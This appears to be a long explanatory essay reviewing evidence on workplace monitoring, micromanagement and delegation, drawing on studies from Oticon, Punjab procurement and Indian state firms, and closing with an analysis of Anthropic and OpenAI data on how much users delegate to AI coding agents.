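*A meta-analysis of the effects of electronic performance monitoring on work outcomes* (Ravid, White and colleagues, 2023) combined 94 samples of workers monitored by technology such as call recording and activity tracking. It found no evidence that monitoring improved performance, but monitoring did increase stress, whatever form it took. Workers had better attitudes to monitoring that was more open and less invasive. An earlier version, *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Digital Surveillance of Workers*, also found that monitoring without an explicit purpose did not improve performance.

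Siegel, König and Lazar (2022) reached a similar result by combining 233 estimates from 70 samples. Monitoring had almost no correlation with performance (−0.01). Monitored workers were slightly more stressed (0.11) and slightly less satisfied (−0.10), and did slightly more to harm their employers, for instance by breaking rules (0.09). A correlation of 0.11 accounts for only about 1% of the variation in stress, so these figures don't support the idea that monitoring generally makes people miserable.

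Monitoring can matter in some cases even though its average effect is zero. It deterred some of the charity callers and had no effect on others, and in the coin experiment it helped only when combined with harsh penalties. A firm can't tell from the average which of these cases applies to it, but it can conclude that monitoring software alone is unlikely to raise output.

In studies without random assignment, cause and effect may also run both ways, since firms may monitor their weaker employees more closely. A computer that records calls also supervises rather differently from Ruth. It doesn't interrupt Daniel or make him defend a half-written sentence, but it doesn't teach him anything either.

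### Help that doesn't feel like control

Managers who supervise closely usually think they are helping, and some are. *Deep Help in Complex Project Work* (2018), by Colin Fisher, Julianna Pillemer and Teresa Amabile, examines when such involvement helps. It follows how people outside a project team at a design firm, often more senior, helped the team with difficult work.

Useful help often took a lot of time. In what the researchers call *guiding*, a helper got a team through a difficult point in several long sessions close together. In *path-clearing*, a helper made shorter visits throughout the project to deal with something the team persistently lacked. Both required much deeper involvement than occasional advice, so a manager can't avoid micromanaging just by keeping her involvement brief.

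Timing matters because people need to know enough about a problem to use advice on it. If Ruth explains everything that could go wrong before Daniel has written a line, he will probably forget most of it. In later advice to managers, the three researchers recommend watching and waiting until people have started the work and run into some difficulty. Waiting conflicts with the instinct to prevent every mistake, and makes sense only if early mistakes are easy to fix.

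The same advice is that managers should say why they are getting involved. Managers also judge their subordinates and help decide their pay, so when Ruth steps in, Daniel may reasonably think he has done something wrong. If she says she has come to help with one problem and that the report is still his, he has less reason to hide what he doesn't know. She then has to leave the report to him, because if she rewrites the first page, he will learn not to trust her assurances.

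The depth of help should suit the problem. Suppose Daniel can't work out whether a client whose orders have dropped for two months is leaving or just running down its stock. Ruth could go through the account's history with him in two sessions of an hour and a half. Hovering would take up those three extra hours in about four and a half weeks. Daniel can also apply what he learns in the sessions to other clients.

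This research describes effective help well, but it doesn't measure how much the help improves the work. It also comes from a firm where people routinely helped each other. The curtain experiment offers a little support from a very different workplace. Managers seemed to visit less often once the curtains were up, and workers reported that the visits were more valuable on average. One line supporter said that managers had often stopped at the line because it was a convenient place to look busy, but now came in because they had a reason to.

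### When watching pays

The earlier example of ten agents suggests how these findings fit together. Supervision gets more from people who would otherwise do too little work or do it badly, and it may get less from everyone else. It raises total output when the gain is larger than the loss, and it is worthwhile when the net gain is also worth more than the supervisor's time.

Close supervision is likely to bring large gains when people profit from bad work, the supervisor can recognise it, and those she catches face consequences. The charity callers met these conditions. Close supervision may also help a novice who has no temptation to cheat, if the supervisor knows the job better and uses her time to teach it.

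Monitoring probably won't change output if people would work in much the same way unwatched, or if nobody acts on the results. The supervisor's time or the cost of the software is then wasted, even though nobody works any worse.

Output is most likely to fall when supervisors enforce a method that workers know is inferior, or treat every departure from it as a fault. It can also fall when a capable person takes the supervision as an insult, though the replications suggest that managers shouldn't assume this alone will make people hold back much work. If good work has several parts and the supervisor can see only one, the others may get worse without her noticing.

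Ruth is better placed than the factory's managers because she has done Daniel's job. In the first few weeks, an hour beside him might prevent real mistakes and teach him to spot a nervous client. That hour should become less useful as he learns, but it still takes up an hour of her Monday. After a year of talking to the accounts every week, he may know them better than she does, and then her corrections could make the report worse.

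## Why do managers take delegated work back?

Suppose Ruth stops sitting beside Daniel and leaves the report to him. Three months later she may be writing it again, either because Daniel brought her one problem after another until she was doing most of the work, or because she stepped in without his asking.

### The subordinate hands it back

*Who's Got the Monkey?* (Oncken and Wass, 1974), one of Harvard Business Review's two best-selling reprints, describes a manager who meets a subordinate, Jones, in a corridor. Jones says they have a problem. The manager knows enough about it to get involved but too little to decide on the spot, so he promises to think it over and let Jones know. The promise moves the next step from Jones to the manager. Jones soon checks on the manager's progress, as a boss normally would.

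The article compares the problem to a monkey that has jumped from Jones's back to the manager's. The manager takes on other problems without noticing. He asks Johnson for a memo, and once it arrives he has to respond. He offers to draft the objectives for Reed's new job, so Reed formally has full responsibility but nothing to do until the draft arrives. If four subordinates each pass him three problems a day, he has 60 by Friday. Clearing them over the weekend would only encourage his staff to pass him more.

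Oncken and Wass recommend that the manager sit down with each subordinate, find a next move that the subordinate can make, and fix a time to hear what happened. They should also agree on how much initiative the subordinate has:

1. wait for instructions
2. ask what to do
3. recommend something, then act on the outcome
4. act, and tell the manager at once
5. act, and report routinely

Oncken and Wass would ban the first two levels. At the third, the subordinate still waits for an answer, so only the last two are delegation in the sense used here.

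The article uses invented cases and has no data, so it can't show how much of managers' work comes to them this way. It also mostly assumes that the subordinate could have dealt with the problem. Oncken and Wass accept that the manager occasionally has to make the next move, but this may happen more often than they suggest. If Jones needs money from another department's budget, his manager can't solve the problem by telling him to think harder about it.

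### The manager steps in

Suppose Daniel finishes the report and Ruth reads it an hour before it goes out. She thinks his warning about one client is alarmist, so she deletes it and tells him to clear any warnings with her in future.

*Hands Off!* (Foss and Foss, 2005) distinguishes these two forms of intervention: overruling a decision, and reducing a subordinate's freedom to make later ones. The following Monday, Daniel sends Ruth a list of twelve accounts and asks which to mention. To answer him, she has to look through the figures for all twelve. That is the hardest part of the report, though Daniel still types it up.

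Daniel is asking on that second Monday because Ruth overruled him and told him to ask, though someone watching only that day would think he was passing his work upwards. Telling him to show more initiative won't help unless she also stops overruling him.

### Authority on loan

Ruth can do this because she never gave up the right to. *Informal Authority in Organizations* (Baker, Gibbons and Murphy, 1999) starts from the fact that a boss can always overturn a subordinate's decision. Formal authority therefore stays at the top, and a boss can only lend decision rights. No court would enforce her promise not to interfere, so it holds only if she has more to gain from keeping it than from breaking it.

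Suppose Daniel proposes one project a month for winning back lost clients. A good project gains the firm £1,000 and a bad one loses £1,000. If Ruth lets every project go ahead, Daniel searches hard and 80% of his projects are good, so the firm gains an average of £600 a month. If he expects her to block projects, he makes less effort and only 40% are good. She blocks the bad ones, and the firm gains an average of £400 a month. Because Daniel makes more effort when Ruth lets every project go ahead, the firm gains £200 a month more that way.

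One month he proposes a project that she can see is bad. Overruling him would save £1,000 now, but he would never believe her promise again, which would cost her £200 in every later month that they work together. If p is the chance each month that they will still be working together the next, she should keep her promise when:

£200 × p / (1 − p) > £1,000

If p is 90%, she can expect nine more months with him. His initiative is then worth £1,800, so she should let the bad project go ahead. If p is 80%, she can expect only four more months, worth £800, so she should overrule him. So a manager who expects to move on soon has less reason to keep her promises.

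A forgiving subordinate is easier to overrule. If Daniel would trust her again after three months, breaking the promise would cost her only about £490 even when p is 90%, so she would overrule him. And however long he bears a grudge, she will block a project that would lose £5,000 rather than keep a promise worth £1,800.

Ideally, Ruth would keep her veto and Daniel would still put in full effort, which would bring in £800 a month. The economist Oliver Williamson argued that firms can't achieve this, because nobody can credibly promise to intervene only when it helps. Nicolai Foss, whose study of a Danish company comes next, thinks Williamson overstated the problem, since delegation is common in real firms.

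The calculation also assumes that a veto discourages Daniel. Foss and Foss built a model in which it can encourage him instead, because he enjoys seeing his projects go ahead. If Ruth approves everything, he gets that pleasure however poor his ideas are. If she blocks only the bad ones, he has to search harder for a good one. Overruling him still does harm in that model, but later, through lost motivation. So Ruth's promise is worth keeping only if Daniel's freedom or goodwill improves his work.

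### Oticon's spaghetti

The market share of Oticon, a hearing aid maker, fell from 15% in 1979 to 7% in 1987. Lars Kolind, who became chief executive in 1988, at first approved almost every expense himself. In 1991 he went to the other extreme with what he called the "spaghetti organization". *Selective Intervention and Internal Hybrids* (Foss, 2001) traces its rise and decline. Any employee at headquarters could propose a project, and people chose which projects to join. Project leaders managed as they liked and negotiated salaries. A committee of Kolind and three other managers approved projects and reviewed them every three months.

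The company halved the time it took to develop products, and between 1991 and 1995 its revenue nearly doubled and its profit margin rose from 1.8% to 12.4%. But the committee often halted projects it had already approved, or changed who worked on them. At a 1995 meeting called "Take shots at top management!", employees complained that managers interrupted projects for no apparent reason, and that Oticon was far better at starting projects than finishing them.

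From 1996, management took back some of employees' freedom. Senior managers proposed most projects, appointed the project leaders and limited those leaders' say over salaries. Employees kept considerable autonomy, however.

Foss thinks the interventions were the most likely reason for the retreat. Management talked about Oticon as a free market, but Kolind and the committee never committed to staying out of projects. They seem to have believed they often knew better than the teams which projects would succeed. Employees learned that management could take back their authority at any time, and they lost motivation.

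The interventions may instead have been a symptom of poorly coordinated projects, with managers stepping in because nobody else could sort out the clashes. About 70 projects ran at once, and management kept records of only the 10 to 20 largest. People joined more projects than they had time for, and leaders poached one another's staff. Foss agrees that this was a serious problem but thinks Oticon could have eased it with a simple limit on how many projects each person joined.

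Kolind was also spending more of his time on companies that Oticon had acquired, and the system may have depended on his ability to persuade people. Alternatively, the disorder may have helped to break up an old bureaucracy, but stopped being worth the trouble once it had produced new products. The timing fits this second explanation, since Oticon began to retreat from the system around the launch of DigiFocus, the first fully digital hearing aid, in 1996.

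We can't tell from one company's history which explanation is right, and several could be. Foss relied mainly on other people's published accounts, plus interviews in 2000 with Kolind and the head of personnel. It's also unclear whether the retreat was a mistake. Oticon's profit margin reached 17.9% in 1999, although most of its later products were developments of DigiFocus.

### Ways of staying out

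After the retreat, Oticon's managers examined projects more carefully before approving them and then rarely stopped them. Employees had less authority, but they could rely on what they had. Ruth could do something similar by telling Daniel in advance that she will correct a wrong figure but won't overrule his judgement of a client.

Managers can also keep themselves from interfering by choosing not to know some details of the work, as Foss suggests. This is easier in a firm with many layers. The curtains in Bernstein's factory had a similar effect. If Ruth reads the report only after it has gone out, she can't delete a paragraph that annoys her, but she also can't catch a glaring mistake in time.

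Foss and Foss recommend removing some of managers' reasons to intervene. If one team's choices disrupt another's work, a manager will keep stepping in to resolve the disruption. Holding spare stock between two stages of production, for example, lets each team change its methods without stopping the other. This costs money, and the firm may lose some of the benefits of close cooperation.

Foss also suggests having managers invest their own money in the company, so that they lose money if their interference harms it. But Kolind had invested about 25 million kroner (roughly $4 million) in Oticon, and he interfered anyway. A financial stake discourages only the interventions that a manager expects to do harm, and Kolind thought his were helping.

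### What the survey measured

In *Tying the Manager's Hands*, Foss, Foss and Vázquez-Vicente (2003) looked for evidence of harm by surveying production managers in Spain's food and electronics industries. They used replies from 329 firms, about 11% of those they had identified. Firms that scored higher on "managerial opportunism", meaning interventions that serve the manager's own ends, had less motivated workers (a correlation of −0.41) and delegated less (−0.24).

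However, the four statements behind that score were about overtime pay, missed holidays, short-term contracts and whether workers felt pressed too hard. None was about overruling a decision or taking back a task. The production managers also rated their workers' motivation themselves, on a single question. The results suggest that workers are less motivated in firms that treat them badly in these ways, but they don't show whether Daniel loses motivation when Ruth deletes his paragraph.

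Opportunism scores were lower in worker-owned firms and where more workers belonged to a union. Foss and colleagues take this as evidence that such arrangements constrain managers. They probably do on holidays and overtime, but a union is less likely to intervene when a manager deletes a paragraph from an employee's work.

Foss and colleagues argue that whether employees accept an intervention depends on why they think the manager intervened, though the survey didn't measure which interventions they accept. Employees may accept even layoffs if the firm is in a severe crisis and managers convince them that the cuts are necessary. But they may resent an intervention that benefits everyone if it looks like a broken promise. People may also come to see freedom they have had for a while as a right, and mind losing it more than they enjoyed getting it. If so, giving Daniel the report and taking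 it back could leave him less motivated than if he had never had it.

Very little direct evidence shows how often managers take work back. Foss describes the interventions at Oticon as very frequent but gives no count, the Spanish survey didn't record broken promises, and García Pont's poll was about an imaginary decision. Software can log each time a user takes a task back from an AI agent, but probably nobody records it when a manager rewrites an employee's paragraph.

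### When to take it back

Taking work back is right when the harm it prevents outweighs the loss of initiative. This is most likely when a mistake would be very damaging, or when the subordinate turns out to lack a skill and can't learn it in time. It can also be right when circumstances change suddenly and many people have to change course together. Foss and Foss warn that a firm will find this difficult if it has made it too hard for managers to intervene.

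A manager can often correct one decision without taking the whole job back. In the earlier break-even calculation, Ruth spent 10 minutes reviewing each report and 45 minutes repairing a bad one. Even if every report were bad, she would spend 55 minutes a week, which is less than the 60 she would need to write it herself. So repair time alone doesn't justify taking the report back. She would need another reason, such as bad reports getting past her review and damaging her team's standing with head office, or Daniel's hours being worth more elsewhere.

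## What does delegating too little cost an organisation?

Ruth can estimate what she loses by keeping the report because she knows how long each part of the job takes. An organisation will find it harder to estimate what it loses by keeping decisions at the top. Governments in Pakistan and India have made this loss easier to measure by giving some officials or managers more authority while others carried on as before.

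### Buying paper in Punjab

In Punjab, a Pakistani province of 110 million people, each government office has an officer who buys its supplies. Before the officer can pay a supplier, the local branch of the Accountant General's office, an independent federal agency, has to approve the purchase. Its auditors can keep asking for more paperwork, and suppliers who expect to wait for their money may charge more.

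In *The Allocation of Authority in Organizations*, Bandiera, Best and colleagues (2021) describe an experiment they ran with the provincial government. They randomly assigned 688 offices to four groups, and 587 of them took part. Officers in one group gained autonomy, those in another could win bonuses for getting good value, those in a third had both, and those in the fourth had neither.

The autonomy was fairly modest. Each officer received 100,000 rupees (about $1,000) in cash to spend without prior approval. For other purchases, auditors could ask only for the documents on a fixed checklist. They could still examine all spending after the financial year ended.

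The researchers compared the prices officers paid in more than 21,000 purchases of 25 ordinary goods, such as printing paper and cleaning products, over two years. They recorded the features of each item to account for differences in quality, and visited offices at random to check the records.

Officers with more autonomy paid 8% to 9% less for the same goods. They didn't buy worse goods or more of them. Officers who were only offered bonuses paid about 3% less, but that difference could be due to chance. The researchers estimate that the autonomy group saved enough to run five schools or fund 75 hospital beds.

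Many more officers said that incomplete paperwork would seriously harm their careers than said overpaying would, which may be part of the explanation. Officers with autonomy also spent more time on purchasing, and the researchers roughly calculate that this explains 62% of the fall in prices. The agents in Fehr and colleagues' card game similarly searched harder when they had the right to decide.

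The officers had this autonomy for only one year. Prices showed no sign of rising again in that time, but someone who wanted to steal might need longer to learn what the auditors no longer noticed.

### When the auditor is the problem

Autonomy mattered most in districts where auditors were slow. Government offices in Punjab lose any money they haven't spent by the end of the financial year, so an auditor who holds up purchases until the last month has a lot of power over the officers. He may just be slow, or waiting for a bribe. Bandiera and colleagues judged how obstructive each district's auditors were by the share of purchases they approved in that month.

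Autonomy cut prices by up to 20% where auditors left the largest share of purchases until the last month, and made no difference where that share was below 22%. Bonuses cut prices by about 6% where auditors were prompt, but had no effect where the share was above 48%. An officer can't do much to earn a bonus if somebody else is causing the high prices.

Bandiera and colleagues hadn't planned this comparison before the experiment, and they chose the cut-offs after seeing the results. The exact percentages therefore deserve less confidence than the average fall of 8% to 9%. But the pattern makes sense, and they set out the reasoning in a model where both officers and auditors can be good or bad. A bad one may be corrupt or just lazy. To illustrate it, they chose these prices for the same item:

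| | No prior approval | Good auditor | Bad auditor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good officer | 100 | 100 | 135 |
| Bad officer | 123 | 113 | 138 |

A good auditor partly restrains a bad officer. Good officers must pay much more when the auditor is bad, and if the officer is bad too, each may want a bribe.

Suppose 40% of officers are bad. Without prior approval, the average price is 109.2. Requiring approval lowers it to 105.2 if every auditor is good and raises it to 136.2 if every auditor is bad, so the government breaks even when about 13% of auditors are bad. In this example, prior approval is worth having only if auditors are much more trustworthy than the officers they check. The break-even point depends on the invented prices, but an organisation deciding whether to require approval needs to consider whether its auditors might misbehave, as well as its front-line staff.

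### Investing without permission

*The Impacts of Managerial Autonomy on Firm Outcomes* (Kala, 2024) studies much larger decisions, made at companies owned by India's central government. Before 1997, their boards needed approval from a committee of officials for major investments. The government then let boards apply for autonomy if their firm had made a profit three years in a row and its assets exceeded its debts. Within limits, a board with autonomy could buy equipment, set up joint ventures and introduce training or early retirement schemes, and only had to notify the government.

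Kala compared firms that had met the scheme's conditions before it existed with firms that hadn't. Comparing firms that received autonomy with those that didn't would have been misleading, because a board might apply just as demand was picking up, or a ministry might favour firms that were about to do well. Of the 165 firms with complete data from 1992 to 2009, 89 had met the conditions, and 67 of those later received autonomy. After allowing for their industries, the two groups had similar trends before 1997.

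The table gives the estimated effect of having qualified early.

| Outcome | Estimated effect |
|---|---|
| Value added (sales minus materials, power and fuel) | up 103% on the level before the scheme |
| Capital, such as plant and equipment | up about 90% |
| Spending on wages and benefits | up about 83% |
| Productivity (what a firm gets from given inputs) | no clear change |
| Markup of prices over costs | up by about half of the average |
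| Chance of building staff housing in a given year | down 14.5 percentage points, from an average of 15.2% |

Boards used their new authority, and the firms' value added about doubled. But the firms also used nearly twice as much capital and labour, so there is no sign that they became more efficient. Part of the gain in value added may have come from higher prices rather than higher output.

The government's shareholding and the number of board vacancies didn't change noticeably, so neither new owners nor a wave of new directors explains the results. Firms that qualified for autonomy early but never received it did no better than firms that hadn't qualified, which suggests that the autonomy mattered, not just the profits that made a firm eligible.

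Kala also split the firms by how much their boards and the government seemed to disagree. Regular dividends were the sign of disagreement, because a government that wants cash will take dividends, while a board would usually rather reinvest. Value added rose by 6.8 billion rupees in firms that had paid dividends in every profitable year before the scheme, and by 3.6 billion in the others. Kala concludes that autonomy has a larger effect where there is more conflict. However, the gap in value added mostly reflects the size of the firms, since the gain was 55% of the average in the first group and 52% in the second. The evidence on wages is stronger, because they rose by 72% of the average in the firms with more conflict and by only 9% in the others.

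Directors may have had their own reasons to expand. In an earlier version of the paper, Kala found that managers of firms with autonomy were later more likely to join a private company's board.

### Better for the firm or for its owner?

It is hard to say whether the Indian government had been delegating too little. The firms produced more value, but the government also wanted staff housing and presumably didn't want its citizens to pay higher prices. In Kala's model, a decision can be good for a firm and bad for its owner.

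In the model, a manager knows whether the market is strong or weak and the ministry doesn't. Both want revenue, but the ministry cares more than the manager about having money left over for other purposes, such as dividends. Suppose investing k million rupees brings in 8√k million in a weak market and 12√k million in a strong one, with the two equally likely. The ministry values a rupee left over as much as 2 rupees of revenue, and the manager values it as much as 1.25.

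If the ministry knew the state of the market, it would invest 4 million in a weak one and 9 million in a strong one. The manager would like to invest about 10 million and 23 million respectively. In a weak market, he would therefore say it was strong, to get 9 million instead of 4. The ministry expects this, so it ignores him and invests 6.25 million either way.

| Who decides | Invested in weak / strong market | Average profit | Average value to the ministry |
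|---|---|---|---|
| Ministry | 6.25 / 6.25 | 18.8 | 12.5 |
| Manager | 10.2 / 23.0 | 25.0 | 8.3 |

Profit here is revenue minus the investment, and the value to the ministry is revenue minus twice the investment. Delegating raises profit by a third but lowers the value to the ministry by a third. Someone looking at the firm's accounts would say the ministry had been delegating too little, and the ministry could reasonably disagree.

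The example also shows when delegation is unnecessary. If the manager valued a leftover rupee at 1.6 or more, he would have no reason to lie about a weak market. The ministry could then ask him about the market and invest exactly what it wanted. This would serve it better than delegating, unless consulting him took so long that the opportunity passed.

### Firms the size of a family

A private owner who keeps every important decision may limit the firm's growth. *Does Management Matter?* (Bloom, Eifert and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment in which randomly selected Indian textile firms received help from management consultants. The better practices raised productivity by 17% in the first year, and within three years these firms had opened more plants.

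The owners trusted nobody outside the family to make any decisions, so a firm didn't grow beyond what close relatives, almost always men, could manage. Limits on managers' time also seemed to stop well-run firms from expanding and driving badly run ones out of business.

However, the 17% doesn't measure the effect of refusing to delegate. The consultants were there to improve how the firms were run, and an owner could have adopted many of the new practices while still making every decision himself. Bloom, Eifert and colleagues think the owners hadn't already adopted the practices mainly because they lacked information.

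To estimate what reluctance to use outside managers costs a whole economy, Akcigit, Alp and Peters (2021), in *Lack of Selection and Limits to Delegation*, built a model of how firms grow. An owner has a fixed amount of time, T, to divide among n products. If he hires no managers, his profit is proportional to:

T^σ × n^(1−σ)

Here σ measures how much profit depends on management. The researchers set it at about 0.47, partly by making the model reproduce the effect of the textile experiment. At that value, a second product adds only 45% as much profit as the first, because the owner has half as much time for each. A third adds 35% and a fourth 30%, so the owner soon stops expanding.

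An owner can keep expanding a firm by hiring managers, but only if they are useful to him. The model estimates that a given manager is about half as effective in an Indian firm as in an American one. The estimate accounts separately for differences in managers' skill, using the jobs that Indian migrants held before and after moving to the United States. Owners in India therefore have less reason to expand. Small firms that would never have grown also survive more easily, because fewer large competitors push them out.

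Akcigit and colleagues calculated what would happen if Indian firms could use outside managers as effectively as American firms do. In the long run, India's income per person would settle at 57.0% of the American level instead of 51.7%. That is a 10% gain in India's relative income, and it would close 11% of the gap. When they changed the model's assumptions, the gain ranged from about 3% to 21%.

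Yet the average Indian firm would grow by only 3.6%. In the model, about nine in ten new Indian firms have no potential to grow, so better managers would help them little. Delegation matters more where many firms are trying to expand. If American firms could use managers only as well as Indian firms do, their average size would fall by about 14%.

Some evidence from Indian firms fits this account. Firms tended to be larger when the owner had a larger family, especially in regions where people were less trusting. Larger firms and firms in more trusting regions were also more likely to hire outside managers. These are correlations, and a successful business might also let its owner support a larger family.

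There is better evidence that keeping control in a family can do harm. Bennedsen and colleagues (2007), whose work Akcigit and colleagues cite, found that family successions hurt firms' performance. To isolate the effect, they used the sex of a chief executive's first child, which is a matter of chance but can affect whether a relative takes over. Other researchers have argued that family ownership has advantages where relations with workers are hostile, so the harm probably varies.

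The 11% figure estimates what India loses because delegation works badly there. It doesn't isolate the loss from owners' mistakes, because in the model every owner delegates exactly as much as is good for him. An Indian owner hires few managers because they would do less for him than they would for an American owner, and he would lose money if he hired more. Some of the estimated loss might come from owners who misjudge outsiders, but the model can't be used to estimate how much.

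### Comparisons that leave room for doubt

Most other evidence compares organisations that already delegated more with those that delegated less. *Management of Bureaucrats and Public Service Delivery* (Rasul and Rogger, 2018) makes this comparison within the Nigerian civil service, using independent engineers' assessments of progress on 4,700 public projects and a survey of management in the organisations responsible. Organisations that gave their officials more autonomy completed more of their projects, while those that relied more on incentives and monitoring completed fewer.

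The engineers' assessments strengthen the evidence because officials couldn't make their own projects look finished. But nobody assigned autonomy at random, so ministries may have given more freedom to officials who were already good at their jobs, and monitored projects because they were going badly. The results are more believable because they agree with those from Punjab, but alone they can't show that a ministry would finish more projects by monitoring less.

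Gunasekar and Sarkar (2019), in *Does Autonomy Matter in State Owned Enterprises?*, used performance contracts between the Indian government and its companies to study autonomy. They found that firms with more autonomy were more profitable and efficient. Both this study and Kala's found evidence that autonomy can make a state-owned firm more profitable, but Kala found no gain in productivity, so the results differ on whether autonomy helps a firm use its resources better. Kala's comparison is less likely to mix the effects of autonomy with the reasons a firm received it.

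Decentralised firms may have an advantage in a crisis. Aghion, Bloom and colleagues (2021) followed private firms in several developed countries through the financial crisis. Kala reports that decentralised firms did better than centralised rivals in the sectors hit hardest. One likely reason is that conditions were changing quickly, and a plant manager would hear about a cancelled order before headquarters did. Decentralised firms may also have been better run in other ways, but that alone should have given them a similar lead in less affected sectors, unless good management matters more in bad times.

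Management advice often relies on a much weaker comparison. Gallup, the polling company, reported that chief executives with a strong talent for delegating brought in 33% more revenue than those with little of it. Gallup studied the heads of companies on the Inc. 500, a list of the fastest-growing private firms in the United States, so the comparison leaves out executives who delegated freely but whose firms stagnated or failed. Gallup also rated the executives' talent for delegating rather than recording which decisions they handed over.

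Even if those executives did delegate more, they may have done so because their firms had grown. In Akcigit and colleagues' model, owners hire managers because their firms have become too large to run alone. A chief executive with $8 million in revenue has more to hand over than one with $6 million. The figure therefore doesn't show how delegating more would change a firm's revenue.

### When keeping control pays

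The officers in Punjab knew their suppliers, and the Indian directors knew their markets. Delegation can put such knowledge to use without anyone having to explain it to a distant official. An organisation gains less from delegating when the person at the top knows just as much. For example, a junior buyer who has never dealt with a supplier may do no better than the auditor who checks his forms.

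The officers also had little room to pursue their own goals. Colleagues told them what to buy, and they mainly decided on the supplier and the price. The Indian directors could decide how large their companies would become, and they chose to expand while building less staff housing. An owner who delegates a decision like that should expect the result to reflect, at least partly, what the manager wants.

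The case for delegating also depends on who pays when a decision goes wrong. The Indian government often had to rescue its companies after bad investments, and in 2010 it announced a $170 million bailout for its airline. It therefore had good reason not to let managers of loss-making firms invest as they pleased. The scheme excluded those firms at the start, so Kala's results can't show what autonomy would have done for them. She suggests that firms that consistently lose money may lack the ability to use it well.

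Autonomy may improve efficiency only when people have a reason to use it that way. Kala contrasts India's scheme with earlier reforms in China, which exposed state-owned firms to more competition and linked bonuses to performance. She cites one estimate that competition and workers' bonuses accounted for half of the productivity growth that followed. The Indian scheme did neither, and a director could satisfy himself and do well on most measures by making the company larger.

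Bosio and colleagues (2020) compared procurement laws across countries and found that strict rules help in most poor countries and do harm in richer ones. Punjab is fairly poor, yet its officers bought more cheaply with fewer controls. Both findings can be true, because an average across countries can hide large differences between one district's auditors and the next. Tight rules can also fail to achieve their purpose. Bandiera and colleagues cite research by Duflo and colleagues (2018) in which giving environmental inspectors less discretion raised costs without reducing pollution.

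An organisation that delegates decisions can often keep some protection by checking them afterwards. VoxDev's *Autonomy*, an article about the Punjab experiment, recommends giving officials more autonomy and rigorously auditing their purchases. This works well for printing paper, because an auditor can compare prices at the end of the year and the government loses little if one officer overpays. It works much less well for a power station or a merger, because most of the money has gone by the time anyone can tell the decision was bad. An owner therefore has more reason to insist on approving those decisions in advance.

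## Do people hand too little work to AI agents?

Managers leave few records of how they delegate, so researchers have had to rely on surveys, students and a few unusual reforms. AI agents leave better records because the software logs when an agent starts work, when it stops and whether its user steps in. The company that runs the software can therefore follow millions of handovers, but the logs don't show what would have happened if the user had handed over more.

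### What the logs show

The fullest study of this kind is Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026). It covers Claude Code, the company's coding agent, and a sample of nearly a million actions by agents that customers had built on Anthropic's models. For Claude Code, the researchers timed each turn, from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user.

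| What Anthropic measured | From | To |
|---|---|---|
| Median length of a turn | about 45 seconds | little change |
| Length that one turn in a thousand exceeds | under 25 minutes (late September 2025) | over 45 minutes (early January 2026) |
| Sessions in which the user approves all actions automatically | about 20% (users with under 50 sessions) | over 40% (users with 750 sessions) |
| Turns that the user interrupts | 5% (users with about 10 sessions) | about 9% (more experienced users) |
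| Interventions per session by Anthropic's own staff | 5.4 (August 2025) | 3.3 (December 2025) |

Experienced users are more likely than new users to let Claude Code run without approving each action, and they also interrupt it more. By default, Claude Code shows a permission prompt, a request to approve a single action, before it does anything. New users who check every step have little reason to interrupt. Experienced users who let the agent run still supervise it by stopping it when something goes wrong.

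Some of this change may have little to do with growing trust. Some users may have wanted automatic approval from the start but taken a while to find the setting. People who reach 750 sessions are also those who liked the agent enough to keep using it, just as the long-serving subordinates in Yukl and Fu's survey were the ones who hadn't left. And experienced users may interrupt more because they attempt harder jobs.

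Users interrupt fewer than one turn in ten, so their interruptions can't be why the typical turn lasts only 45 seconds. Many requests must be small, and the agent sometimes stops to ask a question. On the most complex tasks, it asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than users interrupted it. When Claude Code stopped on its own, it was offering a choice of approaches 35% of the time, clarifying a vague request 13% of the time and asking for missing passwords or access 12% of the time. These stops hand the next step back to the user, which Oncken and Wass described as the monkey jumping onto the manager's back, but some are unavoidable because only the user can supply a password.

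About one interruption in seven looks like a person taking work back from the agent. In 7% of cases people wanted to take the next step themselves, and in another 7% they had received enough help to carry on alone. More often, they were supplying missing technical context or a correction (32%), or the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much (17%). These percentages are rough because Anthropic used Claude to sort the interruptions, and its researchers couldn't read the sessions themselves for privacy reasons.

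### The case for a "deployment overhang"

Anthropic concludes that there is a significant *deployment overhang*, meaning that AI models can handle more autonomy than they exercise in practice. OpenAI and Satya Nadella, the chief executive of Microsoft, make a similar argument, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. All three companies sell AI and would gain if customers used more of it, so the argument needs good evidence.

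Anthropic's first piece of evidence is that the longest turns grew smoothly. If the models' abilities had set the limit, turns should have lengthened abruptly whenever the company released a better model. The agent's success rate on the hardest tasks from Anthropic's staff also doubled between August and December, while the staff intervened less.

Both facts are compatible with people delegating about the right amount. Users need time to learn what a new model can do, so delegation could rise gradually after a sudden improvement even if everyone responds sensibly to what they have seen. The staff may have stepped in less because the agent made fewer mistakes. To show that they had been too cautious in August, Anthropic would need evidence that the August work would have gone just as well with fewer interventions.

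The company also compares its figures with an estimate from METR, an organisation that tests what AI models can do. METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% chance of completing tasks that would take a person nearly five hours. In Claude Code, only one turn in a thousand lasted longer than about 42 minutes. These figures aren't directly comparable, because the five hours measure how long a person would need and the 42 minutes measure how long the agent ran. An agent working seven times as fast as a person would do about five hours of human work in 42 minutes, which would match METR's estimate, but one working twice as fast would do only about 84 minutes of it.

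Anthropic acknowledges that the two figures aren't directly comparable. METR's tests also had no users who could interrupt and no real consequences, and a 50% success rate is a low standard for work that somebody depends on. The typical turn is far shorter than 42 minutes, but we can't conclude much from that without knowing how much work the user had to delegate.

Run time is a poor measure of delegation, even for tracking one product over time. A better model may finish the same job sooner, and an agent that splits the job among several others may finish sooner still, so turns can get shorter while users delegate more. The longest turns did shorten somewhat after mid-January. Claude Code's user base had doubled by mid-February, and Anthropic suggests that the new users may have used it differently and that people had returned from holiday hobby projects to more tightly defined work. But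 if changes in users and projects can shorten the longest turns, they might also have helped lengthen them in the autumn.

### Inside OpenAI

More recent figures come from OpenAI's research organisation, where people delegate a great deal. *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, September 2026) found that before June, the organisation's agents ran for fewer total hours than its people worked. By mid-August, the agents ran for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work. Researchers were giving them longer and higher-level tasks, though high-level planning remained a tiny part of the agents' output.

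Over the previous six months, these researchers had needed to intervene at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. So an agent may be well worth using even if it can't finish such a task alone.

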